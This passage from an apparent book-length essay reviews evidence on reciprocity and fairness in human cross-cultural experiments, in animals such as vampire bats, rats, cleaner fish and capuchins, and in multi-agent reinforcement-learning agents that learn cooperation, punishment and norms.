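Any learner that needs others to work might come to reward work, since people have less reason to make an effort if they get the same pay for doing nothing. This may help explain why productivity matters so widely. No comparable argument applies to lottery winnings, where people's answers differ most. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, warns in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere. In some cultures people believe nothing happens by chance, so someone who leaves a lottery prize with the winner may think the winner was meant to have it.

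Participants from countries with more inequality also chose more of it in the experiment. Tungodden says the researchers don't know whether living with inequality leads people to accept it or accepting it leads to more inequality.

### What children refuse

Children's choices can show which responses to unequal shares come early and which depend on local teaching. In 2015 Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues reported a test in seven societies, in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children sat facing each other, and one could accept or refuse a division of sweets. If that child refused, neither got any. In some rounds the deciding child would get one sweet and the other child four, and in other rounds the shares were reversed.

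By middle childhood, children in all seven societies refused divisions that left them with less. Older children also refused divisions that left them with more, but only in Canada, Uganda and the United States. Both kinds of refusal show what economists call inequity aversion, a willingness to give something up to avoid an unequal outcome.

The first kind of refusal, turning down a smaller share than another child's, is also easier to explain without any concern for fairness. A child may hate to fall behind a rival, and someone known to refuse bad deals will tend to get better ones. A child who turns down four sweets because another child would get only one gains no such advantage, except perhaps a good reputation. Theory therefore gives more reason to expect the first kind of refusal in other learners.

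Differences between societies grow at about the age when children begin to follow local norms closely. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which children's generosity and refusal of unfair advantages began to diverge between societies at around seven to ten years old. Views on merit also change with age. In Norway, most fifth-graders wanted equal shares whatever each person had produced, and hardly any were meritocrats, but by late adolescence most were.

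*Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Norway and Shanghai could redistribute a reward between two children who had done the same task. In Norway, 62% equalised the rewards completely, compared with 19% in Shanghai. Adults in both places tended to agree that children should learn that life isn't always fair, but those in Shanghai agreed more strongly, and people who agreed more strongly left more inequality in place.

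### Favouring one's own group

In experiments, people show group loyalty by being more willing to sacrifice something to help members of their own group. Angelo Romano and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 18,411 people from 42 nations, who played a prisoner's dilemma with a compatriot, a foreigner or someone of unknown nationality. People cooperated more with compatriots, and to a similar degree across the nations. They did so whether their choices were private or public, so a wish to look loyal can't be the whole explanation.

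The bias is similar across 42 nations, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one culture's teaching. But nations are too recent for people to have evolved to favour particular ones, so people probably share a readiness to favour whichever group matters in the situation, much as the Japanese participants described earlier gave extra credit to people who liked the same painter.

How strongly people favour their own group over strangers also varies across societies. *Universalism*, a study of 60 countries, asked people to divide sums of money between strangers and members of their own groups. The answers varied with a country's economic, political and religious organisation, and in countries where people treated strangers more equally, they also tended to trust a wider circle of others. The money was hypothetical, so the answers may partly reflect what people think they ought to say.

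Members of different groups can also have norms for dealing with each other. Lew-Levy and colleagues worked with BaYaka foragers and their Bandongo neighbours, who fish and farm, in two villages in the Republic of the Congo. Among the BaYaka, anyone may demand a share of what someone else has, whereas Bandongo families treat resources as private and keep track of debts. When a BaYaka man hunts for a Bandongo neighbour, a third set of rules applies. He gets the animal's head, tail and guts, and a gift agreed beforehand, such as a headlamp.

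In middle childhood, children's choices in a version of the dictator game came to match those of adults, whether they were sharing with their own group or with outsiders. The researchers had expected children to learn to share within their own group first. Where children regularly see their parents work and trade with outsiders, learning to treat outsiders fairly seems to be as ordinary a part of growing up as learning to treat their own group fairly.

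## Reciprocity and responses to unequal treatment in other animals

So far every participant has been human. Other species come closer to independent trials of social life, and how close depends on how long ago their ancestors parted from ours. These dates are approximate:

| Group | Last ancestor shared with humans |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | 7 million years ago |
| Macaques and mandrills | 30 million |
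| Capuchin monkeys | 40 million |
| Rats and bats | 90 million |
| Birds | 320 million |
| Bony fish | 430 million |
| Plants and fungi | over 1 billion |

Even distant relatives such as starlings and reef fish aren't fully independent tests of convergence, because all vertebrates can learn to avoid what has harmed them and seek out what has fed them. This ability alone might produce some reciprocity. That would still support convergence, since any creature that learns from results has a similar ability.

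An animal reciprocates if it helps another because the other has helped it. Several other kinds of help look the same to an observer. Relatives may help one another because they carry copies of the same genes. According to a rule proposed by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours such help if r × b is greater than c, where r is the relatedness of the two animals, b is the reproductive success the recipient gains, and c is the reproductive success the helper loses. If b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours helping full siblings (r = 1/2) but not half-siblings (r = 1/4). An animal may also give up food to stop a neighbour pestering it, or help because a stronger animal would otherwise attack it.

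Help can also bring a by-product benefit. If a bird feeds another bird's chick, and the chick grows up and makes the group larger and safer, the helper gains from the chick's presence. Biologists call this pseudo-reciprocity. The recipient has no temptation to cheat, because it benefits the helper by doing what it would do anyway.

### Vampire bats

Common vampire bats eat only blood, and a roost-mate may regurgitate some for a bat that comes home hungry. In *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, Wilkinson found that sharing in the wild depended equally and independently on relatedness and on the opportunity to reciprocate. Sceptics suggested that bats fed non-relatives because they mistook them for kin, helped everyone in the group alike, or gave in to harassment.

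Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, tested whether reciprocity, relatedness or harassment best predicted food sharing among captive bats that were equally familiar with one another but differed in relatedness. Over two years they fasted 20 bats one at a time. The help a bat received from another predicted its donations to that bat better than relatedness or harassment did. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if the bats ignored kinship.

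Feeding non-relatives may work as insurance for female vampire bats. In *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, researchers fasted 14 females on six occasions and, for part of the study, kept past donors, including ten close relatives, from feeding them. According to the news report *Study shows vampire bats feed group mates* (2015), females that had fed non-relatives got more food from outside the family when they needed it.

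Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, introduced unfamiliar bats to one another. Pairs began sharing food only after their mutual grooming had increased, and few pairs shared food at all. A bat that starts by grooming loses a little effort rather than a meal if its partner does not reciprocate.

Vampire bats favour kin more when sharing food seems dangerous. Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017), in *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, trapped hungry bats in a lit cage on the floor, so that donors had to leave their dark roost to feed them. Donors also gave less food and gave it less often.

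There is no direct test of how bats treat a partner that stops giving. Carter and Wilkinson concede in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* that the case for reciprocity isn't conclusive without one.

### Rats

Researchers can test reciprocity in rats by controlling which rats help. In *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, Rutte and Taborsky (2007) trained female rats to pull a stick that delivered food to a partner. Rats that others had recently helped pulled more often for an unknown partner than rats that had received no help. This is generalised reciprocity, in which an animal helps anyone if someone has helped it. The animal doesn't need to remember who helped, but it can't single out cheats, so they also receive help from animals that have recently been helped.

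Rats can also be more selective about whom they help. In *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* (Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky, 2021), rats met four partners on four days, some helpful and some not. On the fifth day, each rat met one of the four again and closely matched the amount of help that partner had given. Kinship doesn't seem to explain such choices. In *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, 19 rats chose partners for a joint pulling task by their past help, regardless of relatedness.

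Critics object that the experiments are artificial and that the rats need training. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* responds that rats also groom each other reciprocally without training. The rat evidence is the best of the mammal cases because experimenters changed the partner's behaviour and the rat's behaviour changed in response.

Dogs may not track individuals in this way. In *Working dogs cooperate among one another by generalised reciprocity*, 11 dogs pulled food for a partner more often after receiving help, and it made no measurable difference whether that partner or another dog had helped them. A second group of 10 dogs gave the same result, but with so few dogs, a modest preference for the actual helper could have gone undetected.

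### Grooming in monkeys

Roubová, Konečná and colleagues (2015), in *Whom to Groom and for What?*, found that 17 female Barbary macaques returned grooming, but also groomed friends and relatives more and directed grooming towards higher-ranking females. *The dynamics of grooming interactions* reports how closely six female mandrills matched one another's grooming. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in rank order, the match in how often they groomed was 0.90 in one period and 0.68 in a later one. When the researchers left out grooming that the partner returned immediately, the figure for grooming effort in the later period was only 0.23, which could easily be chance.

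A low-ranking monkey may also groom a high-ranking one in return for support in fights or tolerance at a feeding site. *Grooming Up the Hierarchy* treats this as an exchange of grooming for rank-related benefits. The amount of grooming returned also varies. *Market Powers Predict Reciprocal Grooming in Golden Snub-Nosed Monkeys (Rhinopithecus roxellana)* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2012) found that monkeys returned only about 30% of grooming bouts between males and females. Females initiated more of the grooming, and the imbalance grew when more females shared one male.

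Animals with scarce things to offer can get more than they give. Given the folk theorem, we would expect this kind of unequal reciprocity.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, called its clients. It prefers their mucus, but eating it counts as cheating. Kinship can't explain the cleaner's cooperation, because cleaner and client belong to different species. Some of the cooperation is a by-product of feeding, since parasites are food, but the cleaner still has to forgo the mucus it prefers.

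Clients enforce this in different ways. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* reports that clients that can reach several cleaning stations typically swim off after a bite, while residents with access to only one typically chase the cleaner. It also reports that cleaners cooperate more as an interaction goes on. Mucus becomes more tempting as the parasites run out, but the client also has less reason to stay, so a bite is more likely to end the meal.

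Reputation matters as well. The University of Queensland (2006) reported experiments in which clients spent more time with a cleaner they had seen cooperate than with one whose record they didn't know. This resembles image scoring, except that only one side can cheat. *Helping in humans and other animals* lists experimental evidence for tit-for-tat-like reciprocity, punishment, partner choice and reputation in these fish, which makes them one of the strongest nonhuman cases.

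Threats, like trust, may lead animals to cooperate. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* considers two hypotheses about how male cleaners punish females that cheat. Males might punish regular partners more harshly because they expect to meet them again, or they might punish unfamiliar females more harshly because hurting a regular partner could also hurt themselves. The second hypothesis would help explain why females cooperate more with males they don't know. In *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, Naef and Taborsky (2020) studied a cichlid fish whose subordinates help raise the breeders' young. They prevented subordinates from helping and found that the breeders' response depended on the type of help they had blocked.

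Cleaning evolved separately in shrimp, which gives a rare chance to see whether the same trade leads to the same behavior. According to *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp*, these shrimp don't adjust their service strategically as the wrasse does.

### Starlings that take turns

Superb starlings in Kenya live in groups of 7 to 60, and most members are not close relatives. Up to 16 helpers feed and guard a breeding pair's chicks. In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) followed nine groups for 20 years, through 40 breeding seasons and 410 nests.

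Helpers favoured relatives, with an increase in relatedness from 0 to 0.19 associated with 76% more helping. But even males who had stayed in the group where they hatched gave 62% of their help to non-relatives. Many birds switched back and forth between breeding and helping, which gave those who had received help a chance to return it. Of the 528 pairs in which researchers could have observed reciprocal help, 142 helped each other, on average 272 days apart. With relatedness held constant, birds in reciprocating pairs helped at 2.7 times the rate of others.

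Earl and colleagues considered several alternatives to reciprocity. Larger groups survive better, so a helper might benefit from adding members, but this wouldn't explain why birds preferred to help particular non-relatives. A desire to mate with the recipient can't fully explain the helping either, since about half of the reciprocating pairs were of the same sex.

The analysis does not show that birds help others because those others helped them. It counted a pair as reciprocating if help went both ways at any time in the study, so two birds that simply liked each other's company would produce the same pattern. Earl and colleagues say that only experiments can show how the birds decide whom to help.

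### Is reciprocity rare, or narrowly defined?

Many biologists think reciprocity is rare outside humans. *Game theory in biology* cites a review that concluded that firm evidence is scarce and that mutual benefit, pseudo-reciprocity and coercion matter more. It gives the example of pied flycatchers, small birds that gang up on predators. Field experiments suggested that neighbours reciprocate by joining in. But birds that join late face less danger and benefit if the predator leaves. Birds of other species often join too, and keeping track of favours across species would take surprising sophistication.

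Earl and colleagues attribute part of the scepticism to tit for tat. Axelrod's model led researchers to look for animals that answer each refusal with a refusal and can't choose their partners. An animal that gradually shifts its help from less helpful partners to more helpful ones doesn't fit the model, even though its partners still lose by not helping. They add that researchers have often treated kinship and reciprocity as rival explanations, counting evidence for one against the other, when both can operate at once.

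Reciprocity is also hard to detect. In the starling data, favouritism towards kin was evident after three breeding seasons, but detecting reciprocity took at least 27. A ten-year study would have shown starlings helping their relatives but not reciprocating.

The broader definition may be too loose, because almost any lasting friendship can satisfy it. A good test under either definition is to change how much one animal helps and see whether others treat it differently. Rats and dwarf mongooses both pass this test. In an experiment that Earl and colleagues describe, researchers played recordings that made particular mongooses seem to be keeping watch more, and group mates groomed those mongooses more later that day. The evidence for bats and starlings is still mostly correlational. The broader definition is the relevant one for convergence, since cooperation can last whenever those who don't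 help end up worse off, even if nobody retaliates move for move.

### Trade between roots and fungi

Conditional exchange may not require a brain. Fungi have lived in and around plant roots for over 400 million years, supplying phosphorus and other nutrients in return for carbon. In laboratory cultures, plants sent more carbon to the parts of a fungus that had more phosphorus, and fungi held back more nutrients when their plant had little carbon. *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* reviews these results and estimates, from robotic imaging of fungal growth, that carbon and phosphorus were exchanged in a constant ratio, which was the same for different fungal strains on one host plant.

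There are simpler explanations for this pattern than a market with a fixed exchange rate. *Digging Deeper* discusses a pine experiment, with nitrogen in place of phosphorus, in which nitrogen-rich root tips received more carbon even when they had no fungus, so the plant may simply send carbon wherever it detects nutrients. *Mechanisms of cooperation in the plants-arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi-bacteria continuum* compares the market theory with another proposal, that plants pass on surplus carbon.

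Enforcement may not be necessary for cooperation. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (Grasso, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) simulates the partnership without partner choice. It attributes both the partnership's survival and its collapse to feedback, since each organism's success depends on the other's health. A fungus that starves its only host, for example, loses its own source of food.

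### Grapes and cucumbers

Fairness, unlike reciprocity, concerns how much each individual gets rather than whether to help. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys object to unequal rewards. Two monkeys sat side by side and took turns returning a small rock to the experimenter in exchange for food. When both got cucumber, they nearly always traded. When the partner got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other monkey often kept the rock or refused the cucumber, sometimes throwing it out of the cage. Refusals were most common when the partner got the grape without having to trade. Only females reacted this way, and the main results came from five of them.

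In a control condition, the experimenter put the grape where the partner normally sat, but no partner was there. *Attending to the Outcome of Others* (Fletcher, 2008) recounts Clive Wynne's objection based on this control. The monkeys refused on 43% of trials when a partner got the grape and on 49% when nobody did, so they may simply have been frustrated at seeing a grape and getting cucumber. Brosnan and de Waal had pointed out that refusals fell over the session when the monkey was alone but rose when a partner was present. With five animals, both trends were at most suggestive.

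Joseph Henrich objected that a capuchin that refuses its cucumber makes the outcome less equal, because its partner still gets the grape. If a grape is worth 3 and a cucumber 1, accepting leaves a gap of 2 and refusing widens it to 3. In the human ultimatum game, by contrast, refusing an unfair offer leaves both players with nothing. A capuchin's refusal could still express protest, but it can't be an attempt to make the outcome more equal.

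Fletcher let seven male capuchins choose between two drawers. Each drawer gave the chooser one piece of food, but one gave the partner one piece and the other gave the partner three. The monkeys chose the equal drawer more often than chance when a partner was present, and at chance when alone. Only one monkey showed a significant effect individually. The chooser got the same amount of food either way, so the result doesn't show that capuchins will give up food to avoid inequity. A monkey that merely disliked seeing a rival get ahead would also choose the equal drawer.

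Later capuchin studies split almost evenly. Schweinfurth and Call (2021), in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*, sorted the results by task:

| Task | Sets of results showing inequity aversion |
|---|---|
| Trading tokens for food | 5 of 10 |
| Pulling a bar or drawer | 4 of 5 |
| Receiving food for free | 0 of 5 |

Some laboratories repeatedly found that capuchins react to inequity, while another never did. Schweinfurth and Call suggest that capuchins react only under some conditions, such as when they have worked for the food and aren't hungry. That is possible, but the median study had eight monkeys, and small samples and unnoticed differences in procedure could produce the same pattern.

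### Refusals in 18 species

A 2019 review, *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, described accumulating evidence for inequity aversion in macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins, dogs and other animals. One popular explanation was that it evolves in species that cooperate. Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017) offered some support for this in *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*. They found none in kea, parrots that live in groups but don't appear to cooperate in the wild.

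Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, then pooled the original data from 23 studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They compared refusals when a partner got a better deal, when the experimenter merely showed better food, and when neither happened. Their estimates are easier to read if we suppose that an animal would refuse 10% of the time in the comparison condition:

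| Change | Refusals rise from 10% to | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A partner gets a better deal | 12.6% | 9.7% to 16.1% |
| Better food is on view, whoever gets it | 15.7% | 11.0% to 22.4% |
| A partner gets the better deal, beyond seeing better food | 10.0% | 7.0% to 13.6% |

In Ritov and colleagues' analysis, the only statistically reliable effect is that animals refuse poor food more often when better food is in sight. Whether a partner receives the better food makes no detectable difference. The estimates for capuchins are much less certain, so the analysis could have missed a real effect in that species. It also left out joint tasks and all the dog studies, which mostly count how many commands a dog obeys and often report a reaction to inequity.

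Refusal may be a poor measure of aversion to inequity, because hungry animals rarely turn down food. *Обезьяны проигнорировали единичные случаи несправедливости* (Петрова, 2026) describes a study by Brosnan and colleagues in which only 25% or 50% of trials were unequal. Chimpanzees, capuchins, squirrel monkeys and owl monkeys showed no aversion to inequity, although the same chimpanzees and capuchins had reacted to it in earlier work. Brosnan's team suggests that overlooking occasional unfairness may be sensible, but acknowledges that the test may not detect what the animals notice.

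Refusals may also depend on whether a human hands out the food. In a study by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees refused food more often from a human than from a machine, whether or not a partner was there. They seemed to be disappointed in the human. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, repeated the test with six bonobos and found the reverse, with refusals highest when a machine gave better food to a partner. But each bonobo met only the human or only the machine, so the comparison is between two groups of three. In their other experiment, combined with older data on bonobos, the animals refused more when a partner got better food from a human. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for why the experiment comparing human and machine didn't reproduce this result.

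### Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game

Apes can also play versions of the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer does deprive the proposer. *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021) summarises earlier results in which proposers tended to choose the offer best for themselves and responders accepted most offers above zero. This is how players who care only about food should behave, and it differs from how university students play.

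Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano then gave responders access to an alternative, and proposers made fairer offers while responders rejected unequal ones. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) had two chimpanzees compete to have a third accept their offer, and the offers rose over the trials.

The alternative improves the responder's disagreement point in the bargaining problem. A chimpanzee that can get two grapes elsewhere will turn down one, and a proposer that has learned this will offer more. This requires no sense of fairness, and the share depends on bargaining power, as it does in the long run in Binmore's account of human fairness.

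### Conditional help without a sense of fairness

Across these cases, cooperation that depends on the partner's behaviour appears in lineages that diverged hundreds of millions of years ago. It appears where partners meet repeatedly, as in a bat roost, or where one can leave the other, as on a reef. This is good evidence for convergence in behaviour, although the shrimp show that the same opportunity doesn't always lead to the same strategy. There is no comparable evidence that animals converge on equal shares. Monkeys groom at unequal rates, and apes offer more when the other side has an alternative.

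The behaviour is also little evidence of an animal's concepts or motives. A rat that helps any partner after receiving help needs no idea of a debt, and a client fish that flees when bitten may only be avoiding pain. Rats that match what each of several partners gave them must remember something about those partners, which is a step towards the concept of reciprocity, but they could do this without caring whether anyone gets what they deserve.

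## Artificial agents that learn without human text

Computer programs that learn without human writing offer a more independent test of convergence than animals do. In reinforcement learning, the standard method of learning by trial and error, a program (called an agent) starts by acting more or less at random. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards.

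People still decide which game the agents play, whether the same agents meet again and what earns a reward. They often add more than that, and how much an experiment shows about convergence depends largely on these additions.

### Why independent learners stop helping

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a learning program play repeated rounds of the donation game, where helping gives the other player b = 3 points and takes c = 1 from the helper. At first each program helps half the time, whatever the other has just done, and averages 1 point per round. Ann's program averages 0.5 in the rounds when it helps and 1.5 in the rounds when it refuses, so it starts refusing more often, and Ben's does the same. Once Ben's program helps only one time in ten, Ann's averages −0.7 by helping and 0.3 by refusing, so it refuses even more. Eventually both programs always refuse and get 0.

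At each step, Ann's program correctly identifies the better action against Ben's program as it is at that moment, but Ben's program is learning too. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, so Ann's program doesn't connect the loss of Ben's help to its own actions. Both programs could do better by playing tit for tat, but Ann's gains nothing from returning help until Ben's choices depend on hers, and at first they don't. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, note that agents that independently optimise their own rewards often end in mutual defection, although the repeated game has cooperative equilibria.

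Two independent learners in a prisoner's dilemma can reach high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026). The outcome depends on the discount factor and on the learning rate, which is how far each new result shifts an agent's estimates.

Researchers also test agents in simple video games, where cooperating takes a long series of moves. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used three:

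- In Escape Room, a door opens if enough agents pull a lever at the same moment. Pulling costs 1 and going through the door earns 10. Five agents could earn 17 between them, but ordinary learners never learn to pull the lever and earn nothing.
- In Clean Up, agents earn 1 for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and cleaning the river earns nothing, so ordinary learners rarely clean.
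- In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only where others remain nearby, so an agent that strips a patch destroys it for everyone. Agents can also fire a beam that costs them 1 and the target 50.

### Adding a dislike of inequality

In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues penalized agents for inequality. An agent's reward fell by β for each point it was ahead of another agent and by α for each point it was behind, averaged over the other agents.

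In the donation game, if Ben's program helps and Ann's refuses, Ann's gets 3 and Ben's gets −1. The gap is 4, so the adjusted payoff for Ann's program is 3 − 4β. Helping would have given it 2, which is better if β is above 1/4. If Ben's program refuses, Ann's still does better by refusing. With β above 1/4, the game therefore resembles a stag hunt, in which mutual help and mutual refusal are both equilibria. Programs that start at random will learn to help only if β exceeds α by more than 0.5, because a program that helps a partner that refuses ends up with less than its partner.

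The added motive doesn't reliably lead to cooperation in the video games either. When Mohamed and colleagues let agents see one another's exact rewards in Clean Up, agents that strongly disliked being ahead stopped eating, because an agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning. In Commons Harvest, agents that disliked being behind either almost stopped harvesting or shot one another, and the group's total reward fell to −1,935.

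Mohamed and colleagues did better by hiding agents' rewards from one another. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then used that prediction to estimate from others' behavior what they were earning and could expect to earn later, so a cleaner looked less badly off because apples would soon grow for it. In Clean Up, five of these inequality-averse agents each took about a fifth of the apples, did about a fifth of the cleaning, and earned about 270. Agents that simply valued one another's exact rewards produced more in total, 1,530 apples, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. When agents could see only part of the map, however, the inequality-averse group collapsed.

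The designers built in the dislike of inequality, so its presence is not evidence that learners would acquire it. They also tested many strengths of each motive and kept those that gave the group the best results in trial runs. In 2019, Jane Wang and colleagues came closer to testing whether a motive can emerge. They let an evolutionary process shape agents' internal rewards, which produced motives that encouraged altruistic behaviour.

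### Learners that shape each other

An ordinary learner looks for a change in its own strategy that would raise its payoff if its partner's strategy stayed the same. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced agents that also consider how such a change would alter the partner's next learning step, and how that step would affect their own payoff. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) calls this a change of paradigm.

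Suppose Ann's program plays tit for tat. If Ben's program helps, this lowers its payoff by 1 now but raises it by 3 in the next round, so it learns to help. Unlike an ordinary learner, an opponent-shaping learner in the place of Ann's program would take into account how its own play changes what its partner learns.

By the same calculation, Ann's program does better with a less generous strategy. If it returns help only 40% of the time and never helps after a refusal, Ben's program still gains 0.2 on average each time it helps, so it keeps learning to help. Ann's program averages 2.6 and Ben's 0.2, the same division as in one of the unfair equilibria of the repeated game. Theorists call this kind of strategy extortion. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that when only one of two agents shaped the other, the shaped agent could earn less than it would from mutual defection.

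When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more. Weis and colleagues showed that this can happen without a special mechanism for predicting a partner's learning. Their agents played 100-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma. Half of the matches were against another learner, and half were against a fixed opponent whose chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round were set at random. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work this out during the match and adapt.

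Weis and colleagues found that agents learned to cooperate with each other when they trained against both other learners and fixed opponents without being told which they faced. Agents that trained only against other learners, or that were told whom they faced, ended in mutual defection. The researchers also studied the process in stages. Agents trained against the fixed opponents learned to adapt during a match. A new agent trained against one of these learned to extort it, and two extorting agents trained against each other became cooperative.

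This is much better evidence of convergence than the experiments with added motives, since the agents cared only about their own payoffs. The researchers supplied the repeated game and the variety of opponents, but animals usually encounter both. However, the matches had a fixed end, and perfectly rational players who knew this would have defected throughout. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds is long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, though more capable learners might not.

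Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, designed more of the cooperative behavior into their agent. It predicts how its partner will respond to each of its actions and learns two strategies, one that values the partner's results as well as its own and one that counts the partner's results negatively. It switches between them according to how cooperative the partner is, using a rule that resembles tit for tat. A single agent of this kind could lead an ordinary learner to cooperate when it would otherwise have defected. So a self-interested learner can learn reciprocity from its partner, but in this case people designed the partner to reciprocate.

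### Choosing partners and tracking reputations

Partner choice gives learners a reason to help even if they don't model one another's learning. In our donation game, each agent gets 2 from a meeting where both help, and an agent that refuses to help a helper gets 1 more than that. Helping is therefore the better choice if it leads, on average, to more than half an extra meeting with another helper.

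In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), selfish learners that were paired at random learned to always defect. Those that could choose partners based on past behaviour learned tit for tat, and their use of it encouraged others to adopt it. The designers did not program in this strategy, but they did let agents see what potential partners had done.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment and often found that cooperation rose, fell and returned. As more agents cooperated, exploiting them became more profitable, so exploitation spread until mutual defection was common. Cooperation then recovered. In one setting, cooperation spread within the first 50,000 rounds and stayed.

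*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that partner selection promotes cooperation for a common type of learner, but only if agents differ. If they all cooperate equally often, there is no better partner to choose. It also shows that, in the long run, strategies gather at both extremes, always cooperating and always defecting, so partner selection doesn't guarantee that everyone cooperates.

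Work on reputation has moved from labels that researchers define to ones that agents learn. *The Reciprocity Gradient* traces this change, starting with learners in the donation game whose reputations were public labels. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn to assign reputations to one another and come to share norms for doing so, with no norm defined in advance. However, the training method directly rewards agents for good reputations and penalizes them for bad ones, whereas in the theory of indirect reciprocity, a good reputation is valuable only because others choose to help those who have one.

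### Norms learned from punishment

Agents can also learn what a group forbids by observing whom it punishes. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, using a game with red, green and blue berries. The more berries of one colour there are, the faster that colour grows, so a group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Every agent would rather eat than plant.

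Agents can zap one another with a beam that freezes the target for a while, and a second zap soon afterwards costs the target 10 points. All agents can access a record of every zap and of every chance to zap that an agent passed up. Each agent learns from this record to predict which behaviour the group would punish. It gets a small extra reward for zapping when it predicts that the group would punish the target's behaviour, and a penalty for zapping otherwise.

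Groups of these agents were more likely than groups of ordinary learners to settle on one colour, and they earned more even after subtracting the losses from punishment. But the colour depended on chance differences in early behaviour, and some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred to red or green. Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour therefore seems to apply to artificial learners too. The agents settled on the colour themselves, but their designers gave them the motive to punish as the group does.

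Norms also became harder to learn once they were effective. In a version of Clean Up, agents that kept updating their predictions throughout training did very well at first and then much worse. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest this may be partly because agents forget how to treat a forbidden act once it has become rare and they have no examples left to learn from.

A pointless rule might help agents learn to follow and enforce rules. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) placed eight agents at a time in a world full of berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous and, 100 steps after an agent ate it, cut the value of all further berries to 1. With no rules, agents never learned to avoid it, because they had eaten so many other berries before the poison took effect.

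In a second condition, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that zapped it gained 15 points while the offender lost 35. An agent that zapped an innocent one lost 20. Agents now learned to avoid the poison. In a third condition, a harmless berry was taboo as well. These groups learned to avoid the poison faster, and for part of the training they earned more than groups with only the taboo on the poisonous berry.

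The pointless taboo gave agents more offenders to practise punishing, and chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skill whichever rule was broken. Agents learned to obey only after others had learned to punish reliably. Among the 15 groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend much less time poisoned in the next fifth (a correlation of −0.79). The relation was weaker, and not statistically significant, in groups with both taboos.

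The advantage was temporary, and the experimenters chose both taboos, made offenders visible and rewarded the punishers. Without that reward, each punisher would have lost 20 points, a familiar obstacle to getting anyone to punish. The study is therefore evidence about how learners come to enforce and follow rules, not about which rules they would invent.

### Trained bargainers that fail to agree

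Cooperation is easier to learn when there is only one obvious way to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with several. In the simplest, a version of Battle of the Sexes, the two agents get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The first option gives the larger total, the second is more equal, and tossing a shared coin to choose between them gives the largest product of gains, so the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules each lead to a different choice.

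Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents separately and then matched agents from different pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the new pairs cooperated about as well as the original ones. In the boxing-and-ballet game, they often failed to coordinate. This happened even with opponent-shaping agents that were not trained towards any particular standard of fairness. Different training runs of the same algorithm had settled on different outcomes.

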